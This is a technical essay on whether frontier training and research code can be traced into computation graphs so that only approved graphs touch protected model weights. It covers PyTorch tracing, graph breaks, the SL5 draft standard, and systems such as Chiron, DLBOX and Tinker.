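# Whether traced computation graphs can express frontier training and research code

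## What computation graphs are and why they might guard model weights

A computation graph lists the mathematical operations that a program performs on arrays of numbers and records which operations use which results. Machine-learning software has used such graphs for well over a decade, mainly because a compiler can make a computation run faster when it has the whole graph. More recently, they have attracted interest as a way to protect a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A thief who copies the weights has most of what is needed to run the model, and researchers normally work on a model with Python programs that can read its weights directly. Under a graph-only policy, programs could access the unencrypted weights only as computation graphs, not as general Python code. Researchers would still write Python, but on machines that hold no protected weights, and software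 would convert their code into a graph before anything was sent to the machines that do.

Whether a frontier laboratory could work this way depends on how much of its code makes it through that conversion, and at what cost.

### Running Python and recording it

A neural network is a chain of fairly simple operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Training repeats one step many times. The step runs a batch of examples through the network, computes a loss (a single number measuring how wrong the network's outputs are), calculates how each weight affects the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Most researchers write this step with PyTorch or JAX, two Python libraries.

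By default, PyTorch uses eager execution, which runs each tensor operation as soon as Python reaches the line that calls it. A researcher can stop at any line and print the current values. TensorFlow, an older library from Google, made eager execution the default in its second version. Its developers describe it as a mode for the development phase, because eager code is easy to inspect and debug.

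Tracing is the alternative. A tracer runs a function on placeholder inputs, which have a shape and a number type but usually no values, and records the tensor operations that the function performs. Take this small function, which runs a two-layer network and computes its loss:

```python
def loss_fn(x, target, weights, squared=True):
    print("input shape:", x.shape)
    for W in weights:
        x = sigmoid(x @ W)
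    error = x - target
    if squared:
        error = error * error
    else:
        error = abs(error)
    return mean(error)
```

Suppose `x` is a 4 by 3 tensor holding four examples with three measurements each, and the weight matrices W1 and W2 have shapes 3 by 5 and 5 by 1. The `@` sign multiplies matrices, and the sigmoid function maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. A tracer records seven operations.

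| | Operation | Inputs | Shape of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | matrix multiply | x, W1 | 4 by 5 |
| 2 | sigmoid | result 1 | 4 by 5 |
| 3 | matrix multiply | result 2, W2 | 4 by 1 |
| 4 | sigmoid | result 3 | 4 by 1 |
| 5 | subtract | result 4, target | 4 by 1 |
| 6 | multiply | result 5, result 5 | 4 by 1 |
| 7 | mean | result 6 | one number |

Much of the Python is missing from this list. The `print` ran once, during tracing, and won't run when the graph does. The `for` loop is gone too. Python ran its body twice, so the tracer recorded two copies, and a network with a hundred layers would have produced a hundred. The `if` depended on a setting whose value Python already knew, so Python ran one branch and the tracer recorded only that branch. A researcher who wants the absolute error instead has to trace the code again. The simplest tracers also fix the batch size, so the graph above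 works only for batches of four examples.

A line such as `if loss > 10` is harder to trace because a placeholder contains no number to compare with 10. JAX's tracer stops with an error there, while PyTorch's compiler ends the current graph and returns control to Python, which is called a graph break.

The seven operations cover only the forward pass, from input to loss. Training also needs a backward pass, which the library builds by going through the list from bottom to top and adding operations that compute how the loss changes with each operation's inputs. For W2, this means multiplying the 5 by 4 transpose of result 2 by a column of four error signals, which gives a 5 by 1 tensor, the same shape as W2. The optimizer then subtracts some multiple of that tensor from W2. A whole-step graph contains the forward pass, the backward pass and, in some systems, the optimizer's update. The outer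 loop, which calls the step repeatedly and decides when to save or stop, stays in ordinary Python code.

### From the recording to machine code

The recorded list must go through several stages before a chip can run it. PyTorch's compiler stores the list as an FX graph, and JAX stores it as a jaxpr (short for "JAX expression"). A person can read either format, which has roughly one line per operation. A compiler then translates the list into its own internal representation and rearranges it. JAX uses Google's XLA compiler, and PyTorch usually uses one called Inductor. Either might merge operations 4 to 7 of the table into one, so that the chip doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. Finally, the compiler produces kernels, the small machine-code programs that run on a GPU or another accelerator.

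A graph-only policy has to choose which of these forms crosses the boundary. An inspector sees operations such as "multiply these two matrices" at the FX or jaxpr stage, but thousands of machine instructions at the kernel stage. The earlier stage is far easier to check, but the protected side then has to run the compiler and trust it. Both early forms also leave gaps, because an entry in an FX graph can name an arbitrary Python function and a traced JAX program can call back into Python on the host machine. A gatekeeper would have to reject graphs that do either, and would need a separate review for hand-written kernels.

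### The security motive, and TensorFlow's warning

Any line of a Python script can open a file or a network connection. In *DLBOX*, Hur, Kim and colleagues (2025) call it "remarkably easy" for a developer whose training script has read protected data to send that data over the network or save it to disk. Their claim is about training data, but weights in the same process are equally exposed.

One response is to read the code before it runs, but there is a lot of it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy proposal named after the highest security level RAND researchers defined for AI systems, says the codebases of leading laboratories contain up to billions of lines. It cites an article about Google's company-wide repository for that figure, so the part that touches weights is presumably much smaller. According to *IOValve*, a paper on confining untrusted programs that process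 confidential data, the software used to train language models is so large and changes so quickly that the data's owners find it "all but impossible" to establish trust in it.

The table above, by comparison, has seven entries, drawn from a vocabulary of five operations, and none of them can open a file. A short program could check every entry against a list of permitted operations and reject the graph if it found anything else, without a human reading it. Nevo asks laboratories to harden every interface to the weights, including the ones insiders use, and suggests access through vetted programming interfaces. An interface that accepts only graphs of permitted operations would fit that description.

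TensorFlow's developers are much more wary of graphs. They write in their security notice that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code", because TensorFlow's very large set of operations includes some that read and write files. They know of no good way to detect a malicious graph, and they recommend running untrusted ones in a sandbox. They treat a memory-corruption bug in an operation as a security issue only if a benign production model could trigger it. A laboratory that accepted TensorFlow graphs from a possibly hostile insider would therefore depend on operations whose maintainers don't promise to make them safe against hostile graphs.

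The notice is milder about compilers. It says that compiling a model through the recommended entry points of XLA and JAX "should be safe", but that some of the testing and debugging tools shipped with the compiler are not meant for untrusted input. The assurance about compiling doesn't cover what the compiled program does when it runs.

So the protection comes from accepting only a short list of operations, each tested against hostile inputs, and the graph format adds little by itself.

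Even a perfect list can't stop a graph from leaking weights. If the function in the toy example also returned W1, the graph would output the first layer's weights without using any operation that anyone would forbid. Limits on output help a good deal. If a graph may return only one number per run, an attacker can still make that number a weight instead of a loss, but extracting a model with a trillion weights would take a trillion runs, or more than 30,000 years at one run a second. If graphs may return whole tensors, a single run is enough. A graph-only policy is therefore partly a rule about output, and that part will most restrict research that needs to inspect large tensors.

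### What the SL5 draft standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out rules for code that runs near model weights. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from frontier laboratories, published it in March 2026 as a preliminary draft, version 0.1. The Task Force aims for protection that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls.

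The draft places every system that needs direct access to protected weights inside a weight enclave, an isolated part of a data centre. These systems include those for training, fine-tuning, inference (running the finished model) and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal workings). Control CM-7(5) requires enclaves to refuse all software by default and run only software that has been tested and cryptographically signed. It also prohibits interactive coding environments inside enclaves, which rules out notebooks, where much research happens. The draft allows quick prototyping on the wider isolated network outside the enclaves, using code that has not passed full human review. This includes experiments that AI models write and run themselves in confined machines.

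The second control, SI-7(15), requires the accelerators to verify a signature on everything they execute, including the compiled code for individual operations. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that signatures on separate operations are not enough, because an attacker who controls the host computer could combine approved operations to leak the weights. They call this a composition attack, and the doctored loss function above is a smaller, similar case. As example defences, they suggest that firmware on the accelerator could check that operations arrive in an approved sequence, or that the laboratory could run only fused kernels (several operations merged into one) that somebody has verified not to leak, alone or in combination.

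Neither control requires computation graphs, though a laboratory could choose them to meet the draft. As worded, CM-7(5) would allow a signed and tested Python program as readily as a graph. Graphs do suit the draft's purposes, because a graph fixes the order of its operations in advance, which an approved-sequence check needs, and automatic checking might make it practical to sign many new programs a day. The draft also leaves open whether the stronger mechanisms would work. An appendix of unresolved questions includes whether workload-integrity mechanisms, such as approved sequences and fused kernels, are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability, which together make up nearly everything a laboratory does with its weights.

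### Earlier systems with a similar division

The idea of separating a researcher's code from the machinery that runs it predates concern about frontier weights. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for customers who want a cloud company to train a model on their private data without seeing it. The company also wants to keep its model design secret, so the customer cannot read the code.

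Chiron runs the company's design code in a sandbox inside a hardware-protected area of the processor. Once that code has access to the customer's data, the sandbox cuts it off from the network and storage. The design code describes a model with Theano, an early graph-building library. One of the paper's examples is a two-layer network much like the one above. The design code then passes the description (inputs, loss and weight updates) to a trusted copy of Theano outside the sandbox. The trusted copy compiles the description into a training function, which the design code calls once for each batch. The design code can request the loss or the gradients during training, but it never supplies its own machine code.

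This division of labour is close to what a graph-only policy would need, and it worked. On CIFAR, a standard set of small images, Chiron trained 4 to 20% more slowly than ordinary Theano when it exchanged weight updates without a fixed schedule. Those times are partly estimates, because no processor on sale had the features Chiron required, so the team added modelled delays to its measurements. Hunt and colleagues report a 16% slowdown on a larger image set, but the hours in their table show Chiron finishing slightly sooner than Theano, so that figure is hard to use.

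Chiron still has limited relevance to frontier weights. It protected training data, ran only on CPUs, and trained networks of 2.3 and 6 million parameters. It relied for safety on the sandbox and on trust in Theano's compiler, with no model-specific checks, so it offers no evidence that inspecting a graph catches an attack. Theano's users were also already writing graphs by hand, so nobody had to convert years of eager PyTorch code.

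The DLBOX system of Hur and colleagues is closer to how developers work now and does not need a graph-only rule. The developer's PyTorch script runs in one process, and the protected data sits in another, inside a confidential virtual machine. The script holds handles, which refer to protected objects without revealing their values. When the script requests the mean of a protected tensor, trusted PyTorch code computes it in the protected process, and the script receives another handle. The average slowdown was 4%, on models no larger than the likes of BERT and GPT-2. It was probably this low partly because the main training run crosses the boundary between the processes as a single call. Developers cannot look at individual samples or read error messages that arise while the system processes the data, unless the data's owner permits an exception.

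A handful of web searches found no laboratory that has adopted a graph-only policy for weights, and no published proposal for one. Laboratories disclose little about their internal access rules, so this is weak evidence about what they do in private. An Anthropic white paper on keeping weights confidential in trusted hardware covers only inference. An informal forum comment, *Did you consider using hypervisors with guest OSes or VMs*, comes closer to a graph-only policy. It suggests running the Python code in one virtual machine while a separate, privileged program holds the weights and controls the accelerator.

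### Three tests for a laboratory's code

There is no working example to examine, so the practical question has to be settled separately for each kind of code, using three tests. The first is whether a graph can express the code without returning to Python partway through. The second is how fast the graph runs compared with the eager or hand-tuned version it replaces, including the time the compiler takes whenever something changes. The third is how much extra work researchers must do, both in the initial rewriting and in every later experiment, when someone who would once have added a `print` and rerun the script has to trace, submit and wait.

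## Deciding which code has to become a graph

A team can narrow the problem before applying those tests, because much training code never reads a weight. The same program that trains a model also reads files, picks learning rates, draws charts and restarts after crashes. Code that does arithmetic on the weights, or on values computed from them such as gradients and activations (the outputs of layers inside the network), has to go into a graph, and the rest can stay in the outer loop as ordinary Python.

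A few jobs fit in neither place. Saving a model writes every weight to storage, and a graph of harmless operations cannot write a file. These jobs need a trusted service on the protected side. The laboratory's infrastructure team writes and reviews the service once, and everyone else calls it.

### Sorting the code

| Code | Where it goes | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Data loading | Outer loop | Batches of examples go in |
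| Forward pass, loss, backward pass | Graph | The loss comes out |
| Optimizer | Graph | The learning rate goes in |
| Learning-rate schedule | Outer loop | One number per step goes in |
| Checkpointing | Trusted service | A name goes in |
| Evaluation | Graph or trusted service for the answers, outer loop for the grading | Questions go in, answers come out |
| Logging | Outer loop | Whatever numbers the graph returns |
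| Failure recovery | Trusted service and outer loop | Status reports come out |

The optimizer goes inside the graph because it handles as much sensitive data as the model does. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, so its stored state has twice as many numbers as the model. The schedule that sets the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) depends only on the step number and can stay outside, as long as the graph takes the learning rate as an input. If the tracer records the rate as a constant (a case of specialization), the team has to trace again every time it changes, which under most schedules is every step.

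Data loading is an easy case unless the model is used to select its own data. A team that keeps only the examples its model does poorly on needs a graph that scores each example and returns the score.

Checkpointing code needs the most care because it normally saves the model's weights to a file, which is what a thief would want to do. The trusted service should accept a name, write an encrypted file and return only a confirmation. Some work on checkpoints is still arithmetic. For example, a small graph can average the weights of two saved models with an addition and a multiplication per tensor, provided the result stays on the protected side.

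Recovery from a hardware failure involves both the trusted service and the outer loop. Only the service can reload the weights onto a replacement machine, but the loop tracks which batches the model has already seen. They have to store the step number and data position with each checkpoint, or the loop will repeat or skip batches after a restart.

Evaluation is easier to divide into graph and non-graph code. Producing an answer needs the weights, while grading it usually means comparing text or running a test program, which ordinary Python does well. The answers are also sensitive. Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets to protect, since a rival could use them to train an imitation.

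### Handles

The outer loop still has to refer to the weights, so it uses handles. In the sketch below, `state` is a handle for the weights and the optimizer's averages.

```python
state = service.load("run-12/step-4000")
for step in range(4001, 8001):
    batch = next(data)
    rate = schedule(step)
    state, loss = train_step(state, batch, rate)
    log(step, loss)
    if step % 1000 == 0:
        service.save(state, f"run-12/step-{step}")
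```

Only `train_step` is a graph. It returns a new handle and one ordinary number, the loss, which the loop can print or compare with a threshold. If the loop tried to print `state`, it would get only a name, not the values. This protects the values only if the service restricts which handles it will exchange for them.

Handles don't require graphs. DLBOX, the system for protecting training data described earlier, issues them one operation at a time. Hur and colleagues measured an overhead of about 2.8 milliseconds per operation, roughly half of it from the call between the two processes. That is fine for someone typing commands, but a model with a hundred layers and fifty operations per layer needs about ten thousand operations for a forward and backward pass, so the overhead would be 28 seconds per step. A script could hide some of that delay by sending requests without waiting for earlier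 ones to finish, whereas a graph sends all ten thousand operations in one call.

### One graph or several

A strict policy would allow only one graph covering the whole step, as in the sketch, while a piecewise policy would let a researcher split the step into several graphs and run ordinary code between them.

A researcher might want the split when training some models that find objects in images. Such a model proposes a list of objects, and the training code has to pair each proposal with a real object in the picture before computing the loss. Researchers often do this with a standard matching routine from a scientific Python library. The routine needs actual numbers, and a tracer can't record it. Under a piecewise policy, one graph returns a score for each possible pair, the library finds the best matching, and another graph takes that matching and finishes the step. Under a strict policy,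 somebody has to rewrite the routine as tensor operations or give up the method.

The drawback is that outside code now sees intermediate values, some of which reveal the weights almost directly. In the toy network from the previous section, the first operation multiplies the input x by W1. If a researcher may choose x and read the result, three examples that form an identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) return W1 exactly. Any three linearly independent examples would also reveal W1, with a little algebra. Weights are much harder to recover from values at the end of a deep network, so a piecewise policy has to specify which intermediate values outside code may see.

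The amount of data released at each step also matters. Language models produce a log probability for each token (a word or piece of a word), which measures how much probability the model assigned to it. With a batch of a million tokens, releasing the log probabilities would take a million steps to output as many numbers as a trillion-weight model has weights. Releasing only the loss would take a trillion steps, and releasing a layer's activations, at perhaps 10,000 numbers per token, would take a hundred. These counts are only limits on how fast an attacker could smuggle weights out, and real extraction might be much slower, but they suggest that log probabilities are tolerable to release and activations mostly aren't.

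Splitting the step also lets outside code choose the order in which the graphs run. This makes possible again the composition attacks that worry Thiergart and colleagues.

### Tinker, a commercial service with the same division

The closest thing to a working example is Tinker, a service for fine-tuning language models that the AI company Thinking Machines launched in October 2025 (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, 2025). Tinker is meant for convenience. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and customers can download their fine-tuned versions too. But the code divides in nearly the same place. The company's user overview, *Tinker*, explains that the customer writes "a simple loop that runs on your CPU-only machine", including the data and the loss, while the company runs the training on its GPUs and handles hardware failures.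 The service covers models from one billion to more than a trillion parameters.

The interface is small. The calls documented in Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* fit the inventory above quite closely:

- `forward_backward` takes a batch and a loss, runs the model and accumulates the gradients. `forward` runs the model without computing gradients.
- `optim_step` updates the weights. The customer passes the learning rate with each call, so the schedule stays in the customer's loop.
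- `save_state` saves a checkpoint and returns a path such as `tinker://run-id/weights/checkpoint-001`, which works as a handle.
- `sample`, which belongs to a companion client, generates text from the model.

Each call immediately returns a future, an object that stands for a result the service hasn't finished computing. The service executes requests in the order it receives them, so a loop can send `optim_step` without waiting for the gradients. The GPUs then don't have to sit idle while messages cross the network.

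Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* lists seven losses that Tinker customers can pick by name, one for supervised learning and six for reinforcement learning. Researchers can also write a custom loss in ordinary PyTorch, in which case Tinker works as a piecewise system. The service runs the forward pass and sends back the log probabilities. The researcher's computer calculates the loss and its derivative with respect to each log probability, then sends the derivatives to the service. The service multiplies each log probability by its derivative, adds up the products and runs the backward pass on the sum.

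By the chain rule, this gives the exact gradient without the service needing the researcher's function. Suppose the loss is the square of a single log probability, and the model returns −2. The loss is 4 and its slope is 2 × (−2) = −4, so the service backpropagates through −4 times the log probability. A weight change that raises the log probability by 0.001 lowers this product by 0.004 and, to first order, lowers the true loss by the same amount.

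The method requires an extra forward pass. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* reports that a step takes 1.5 times the arithmetic of a normal one and up to three times the elapsed time, which it attributes to scheduling. The arithmetic figure would probably be nearer 1.3 times if all the model's weights were being trained, because a full backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Tinker's backward pass takes less, for a reason explained below.

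Thinking Machines has since added a faster route that looks a lot like a graph-only policy. Version 0.39.0 of its software, released in November 2026 according to its *Tinker Python SDK*, includes an early test version of a function called `create_custom_loss`. It traces the researcher's loss with torch.fx, the PyTorch tool that produces FX graphs, and uploads the graph to run beside the model where the server supports that. Under the rules in Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient*, the loss function may use only PyTorch and Python's `math` module. It can't branch on tensor values or use tensors from outside the loss function, and it may return only the loss and any metrics, each as a single number.

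The traced version needs only one forward pass, but it can express less because it processes one training example at a time and adds up the results. The preference loss in Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 202*, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, needs the log probabilities of both answers together, so it works only with the slower method. Researchers can choose either method on Tinker. A strict policy would leave only something like the traced version, which would have to handle groups of examples to be of much use.

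### What Tinker leaves out

Tinker's customers can't add new kinds of layers or otherwise change a model's architecture. They pick a model from a list and choose whether to train its attention layers, its MLP layers and its output layer. None of the documented calls returns activations, so a loss can use the model's predictions but not those internal values.

Tinker users also can't train all the weights, because the service uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix at the default rank of 32, the thin matrices hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The backward pass takes less computation because the service doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights. In documentation from October 2025, Thinking Machines listed full fine-tuning as a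 future feature, and the current overview still lists only LoRA.

That restriction comes from the service, not the interface. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a server with very similar calls that supports both LoRA and full-weight training, and Fireworks AI offers full-parameter training alongside a Tinker-compatible client. Together AI also advances the learning-rate schedule inside its `optim_step`, so that item in the inventory can go on either side.

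Optimizers are a better guide to the friction a laboratory should expect. Tinker's customers can't write their own. When Thinking Machines developed a new optimizer called Dimuon, it added it to the service alongside AdamW, a variant of Adam, and customers must choose between the two when they create a training client. Thinking Machines' *What's new* also describes StableReinforce, a reinforcement-learning loss for cases where the model generating answers has drifted from the model in training. This loss requires the service to record extra information while it generates text. Both ideas needed server changes that only the company's staff could make. If a laboratory copied Tinker's fixed menu of functions, its researchers would often have to wait for the infrastructure team. Accepting any graph of permitted operations would avoid much of this waiting, since an optimizer is only arithmetic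 on weights and gradients.

There is reasonable evidence that people can fine-tune models this way. Baseten, another cloud company, copied Tinker's classes and method names for its own product, and University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* teaches the loop. In research, Thinking Machines reports that Dimuon reached a lower loss in fewer steps than AdamW in its supervised tests and about matched it in reinforcement learning. These are the vendor's own fine-tuning results. They don't show whether a team could design a new architecture or pretrain a frontier model through such an interface, and Tinker currently supports neither.

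A laboratory that adapted Tinker to protect weights would also have to remove or restrict the function that exports them in standard formats. Tinker can already encrypt exported files to keys the customer supplies, so the laboratory might keep the function but allow only keys held inside the weight enclave.

### DLBOX and the attempt to recognise benign training

Tinker will train on whatever the customer sends, for any purpose. DLBOX instead tries to establish whether a developer's code is genuine training. Hur and colleagues start from the idea that ordinary training treats every example alike, whereas code that smuggles data out through the finished model usually singles some examples out. They therefore set three rules: every example must go through the same preparation, every gradient must come from a loss computed the same way for each example, and the updates must use all the examples.

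The system checks the first rule by recording the operations applied to each example and comparing the records. It checks the second by inspecting the loss function's code, which may use no variables other than the example it receives. (Tinker's traced losses have nearly the same restriction.) It checks the third by confirming that the dataset contains every example once. The developer has to use standard PyTorch templates for the dataset and the training step so that the system can find the code it needs to check.

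On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images, an attacker could recover 17,060 images from one returned model if the only check was that the file had a model's format. Also requiring the model to perform well on its task cut this to 2,470. With all three rules, none of the attacks that the team tried recovered an image that met the team's criteria.

However, they would do little to protect weights. DLBOX gives the developer the trained model at the end, which a weight-protecting system has to prevent, and a training run that treats every example fairly can still print W1. The operation histories are more useful, because a piecewise policy could attach one to each handle and release a value only if it came from an approved sequence of operations, such as a complete forward pass ending in log probabilities.

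Judging intent also hinders legitimate work. Hur and colleagues acknowledge that their rules reject both resampling, a common technique that repeats examples from rare categories, and a method that blends two images into one. They suggest ways to generalise the rules to allow these methods. But a frontier laboratory tries new training methods all the time, and someone would have to decide whether each one was benign. A limit on operations and outputs doesn't require that decision. Resampling, for example, changes which examples go into the graph but not the graph itself.

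## Capturing a PyTorch training step without graph breaks

Tinker's traced losses are small functions that researchers write to fit the rules. A laboratory's training step is much larger, and its programmers probably wrote most of it without such rules in mind. PyTorch's main tool for turning such code into graphs is torch.compile. Its developers built it to make programs faster, so when it reaches code it can't record, it lets ordinary Python run that code and then resumes recording, a fallback that a strict graph-only policy removes.

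### How torch.compile builds a graph

A researcher uses torch.compile by adding one line above a function. The function below computes a loss and scales it down if it is large.

```python
@torch.compile
def scaled_loss(error):
    loss = (error * error).mean()
    if loss > 10:
        loss = loss / 10
    return loss.sqrt()
```

torch.compile does no work until the program calls the function. By then Python has translated the function into bytecode, a list of simple instructions such as "load this variable" or "multiply". Dynamo, the part of torch.compile that does the tracing, uses a hook in the Python interpreter to step in just before the bytecode runs, as PyTorch's documentation explains. It then works through the instructions one at a time with a fake tensor in place of `error`, and adds each tensor operation to an FX graph.

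Here Dynamo records a multiplication, a mean and a comparison with 10. The next instruction branches on the result of the comparison, which the fake tensor can't supply, so Dynamo breaks the graph. It compiles the operations recorded so far and replaces the function's bytecode. The new bytecode runs the compiled operations, lets Python evaluate the `if` with the actual value, and then continues into one of two graphs, one with the division and the square root and the other with only the square root. Dynamo compiles each of these graphs the first time a call reaches it.

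The function still returns the right answer, and the researcher may never notice the break, but the function runs somewhat slower. The GPU has to finish the first graph and send the result of the comparison to the CPU, then sit idle until Python starts the next graph. The compiler also can't merge operations on opposite sides of the break.

With each graph, Dynamo records guards, the conditions under which the graph is valid. In this example they would check that `error` is still a tensor with the same number type and shape. On later calls, Dynamo checks the guards and reuses the compiled graph if they all pass. If no stored graph fits, Dynamo traces the function again and stores the new version. *Trident* (2026), a paper on reducing the overhead of these checks, points out that they take time on every call, even when nothing has changed.

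How often guards fail depends on how much the tracer fixed in advance. According to *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)*, a status report by a PyTorch developer (ezyang, 2025), torch.compile first fixes every tensor size and Python setting the function uses. If a size later changes, it traces again and tries to leave that size as a symbol, whereas a changed setting makes it create a new graph for the new value.

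In ordinary use, retracing only causes a delay. Under a graph-only policy, each new graph would have to pass inspection before it could run near the weights, so a guard that fails halfway through a long run could stop it. A team could find these cases in advance by running an unprotected model with the PyTorch setting that turns every recompilation into an error.

A similar option, `fullgraph=True`, makes Dynamo raise an error at the `if` above instead of splitting the graph. A strict policy would in effect apply this option to everything, because the protected side has no general Python to fall back on. A graph break that would otherwise slow the step slightly would then prevent it from running.

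A piecewise policy could allow the example. Outside code would receive True or False, choose the next graph and pass `loss` along as a handle. This releases one bit per step, much less than releasing the loss would. A break in the middle of a large model would require handles for many more tensors, and each extra branch adds another sequence of graphs for the gatekeeper to approve.

Passing the `fullgraph` check also doesn't necessarily show that the whole training step can be captured, because the check covers only the function the researcher chose to compile. For example, ezyang suggests compiling just the repeated transformer block to save compile time. That block could pass even if the loss, the optimizer or the code that joins the blocks would fail.

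### Fundamental causes and gaps in the tool

Some graph breaks are inherent to tracing because the code depends on values that are computed only when the graph runs. For example, Dynamo cannot determine beforehand whether `loss > 10` is true. The same problem arises when code reads a tensor's value into Python with `.item()`, passes a tensor to an outside library that needs actual values, or uses an operation whose output size depends on the data, such as selecting all the positive entries of a tensor.

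Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, are especially prone to graph breaks. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026), a paper on running these models, attributes the breaks in their routing code to branches on tensor values and operations with variable output sizes. Researchers can often move a branch's choice inside the graph, but they have to rewrite the code by hand.

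PyTorch's *Common Graph Breaks* (2025) lists a setting that keeps values read with `.item()` in the graph as unknown numbers. This should prevent a graph break if later code only does arithmetic with those values, but not if it branches on them.

Other breaks occur because Dynamo imitates Python's behaviour feature by feature, and has to break the graph at any feature it doesn't support yet. Functions written in C are a common cause, because they have no bytecode for Dynamo to read and need separate support. Printing and logging also break the graph, because they have effects outside it. Dynamo handles changes to Python objects, such as appending to a list, better. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026), a study of 123 confirmed Dynamo bugs from a single year, describes how Dynamo records these changes during tracing and applies them later.

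One of PyTorch's standard workarounds, wrapping hard-to-trace code in a custom operator, would fail under a graph-only policy. The operator appears in the graph as a single entry, and the tracer skips the code inside it. That code can be ordinary Python, which a gatekeeper couldn't accept.

### make_fx and torch.export

PyTorch has another tracer, make_fx, that avoids most of the gaps in Dynamo. It runs the function in the ordinary Python interpreter with fake tensors as inputs and records the operations that reach ATen, PyTorch's library of basic tensor operations. Unusual Python features rarely cause problems because the interpreter executes them as usual. make_fx still raises an error when the code branches on a tensor's value.

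Because make_fx keeps no guards on the Python settings it ran with, a researcher who changes a setting and reuses the old graph gets no warning. This is less of a problem under a graph-only policy than in everyday work, because the submission software could retrace the code every time.

torch.export is the closest match to what a graph-only policy needs. It produces one complete graph ahead of time, to run without the original Python, and stops with an error if it can't. It can trace through Dynamo or, in its non-strict mode, run the Python with fake tensors as make_fx does. PyTorch's tools for running such graphs are more mature for finished models than for training. In August 2025, ezyang wrote that ahead-of-time compilation was available for inference and that developers were still working on it for training.

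None of these tools determines which operations a gatekeeper should permit. According to ezyang, the exact set of operations at each stage of compilation is undocumented and closely tied to Inductor. A laboratory that wanted a short approved list would have to choose a stage, test which operations its models produce there, and probably retest after each PyTorch upgrade.

### How often open-source models break

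According to survey notes titled *torch.compile*, the PyTorch 2 paper by Ansel and colleagues (2024) reported that Dynamo captured 99% of more than 180 models, compared with about 50% for the older TorchScript. Compiled training ran 1.41 times as fast as eager training on average. The 99% figure is weak evidence about a graph-only policy, because it almost certainly includes models that Dynamo split into several graphs. Dynamo returns to Python at code it can't record, so it rarely fails outright.

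*GraphMend* (Kashmira, Flautner and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful count of graph breaks. It covers 195 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models: the 100 top trending, the 30 most downloaded and 65 chosen at random. Only 27 of the models had any breaks, with 147 in total. The paper also presents a tool that rewrites a model's source code before Dynamo processes it, and makes a change only if it can establish that the model's behaviour stays the same. The tool removed 107 of the breaks, or 73%. The totals below add up the causes listed for each model.

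| Cause | Breaks | What GraphMend does |
|---|---|---|
| Branch on a tensor's values | 53 | Computes both branches and selects one result |
| Logging call | 52 | Writes the message after the graph has run |
| Operation whose output size depends on the data | 35 | Leaves it alone |
| Check that raises an error | 5 | Moves the check into the graph |
| Value read with `.item()` | 2 | Leaves it alone |

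These results are encouraging for ordinary models. The 168 models without breaks and the 21 that GraphMend fixed completely make up 97% of the sample. More than a third of the breaks came from logging calls. In the models the team observed, these calls wrote fixed text such as deprecation warnings, so a programmer could delete them.

Graph breaks caused by branches take more work to remove. Kashmira and colleagues describe a function in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with three `if` statements, only one of which breaks the graph. That statement compares a sequence length with a threshold, and a developer has to look several lines earlier to learn that the length came from a tensor. Removing the break meant rearranging both branches and the code that stored their results.

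Developers have had little reason to remove graph breaks. Removing them made forward passes 1.05 to 1.39 times as fast after the first run. The first run itself had a larger average speedup, of five times, because PyTorch traces and compiles each fragment separately. Breaks that slow normal use so little can stay in a codebase for years, until a graph-only policy requires removing them all.

Kashmira and colleagues tested only forward passes for inference, leaving out the backward pass and optimizer that a training step needs. Their sample had only one model clearly labelled as a mixture of experts, an architecture many recent frontier models use. That model, moe-minicpm-x4-base, had 15 graph breaks, all caused by variable sizes, and GraphMend removed none of them.

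PyTorch's *Nested Graph Breaks* (2026) describes a change to how Dynamo handles breaks inside nested function calls. Dynamo could previously resume only in the outermost function, so one break ten calls deep turned into about ten breaks. The developers ran 82 open-source models with breaks in training and inference modes, with and without the change. Seventy-six gave correct results either way and five failed either way. The last, an image model, began to fail in training with the change because of what the developers identify as a fault in Inductor.

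The change removed up to two-thirds of a model's breaks. Longformer, a language model for long texts, went from six to two, and an object detector went from 19 to 12. But none of the nine models that PyTorch lists in detail reached zero. ResNet-50, an image classifier with a very regular structure, went from seven breaks to five in the benchmark's training run. The two removed breaks came from the optimizer and gradient-scaling code around the model, which a study of forward passes would miss.

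Five graph breaks are better than seven for speed, but a policy that allows none rejects both versions. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* found that, for the mixture-of-experts model it tested, a configuration with no graph breaks was three times slower than the fastest one. A team that had to remove every break might therefore lose much of its throughput.

### What breaks in frontier training code

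Frontier training code is harder to capture than these samples. The Hugging Face models mostly run on one GPU and use standard PyTorch layers. A frontier run spreads the model over thousands of accelerators, mixes communication with arithmetic, and often includes hand-written kernels and backward passes. ezyang says PyTorch's developers don't generally expect Dynamo to trace "highly optimized distributed framework code".

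Large training projects have reported difficulty capturing their training code as graphs. PyTorch's *maximizing training throughput*, an older report, describes a team that compiled Meta's Llama code and hit so many graph breaks that training slowed down. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B* guide says that capturing a full training iteration is "extremely challenging in practice". The guide covers CUDA graphs, which record GPU kernel launches instead of tensor operations, but some of the obstacles are the same. NVIDIA's training stack combines four libraries, and code in any of them may branch in Python or wait for a value from the GPU.

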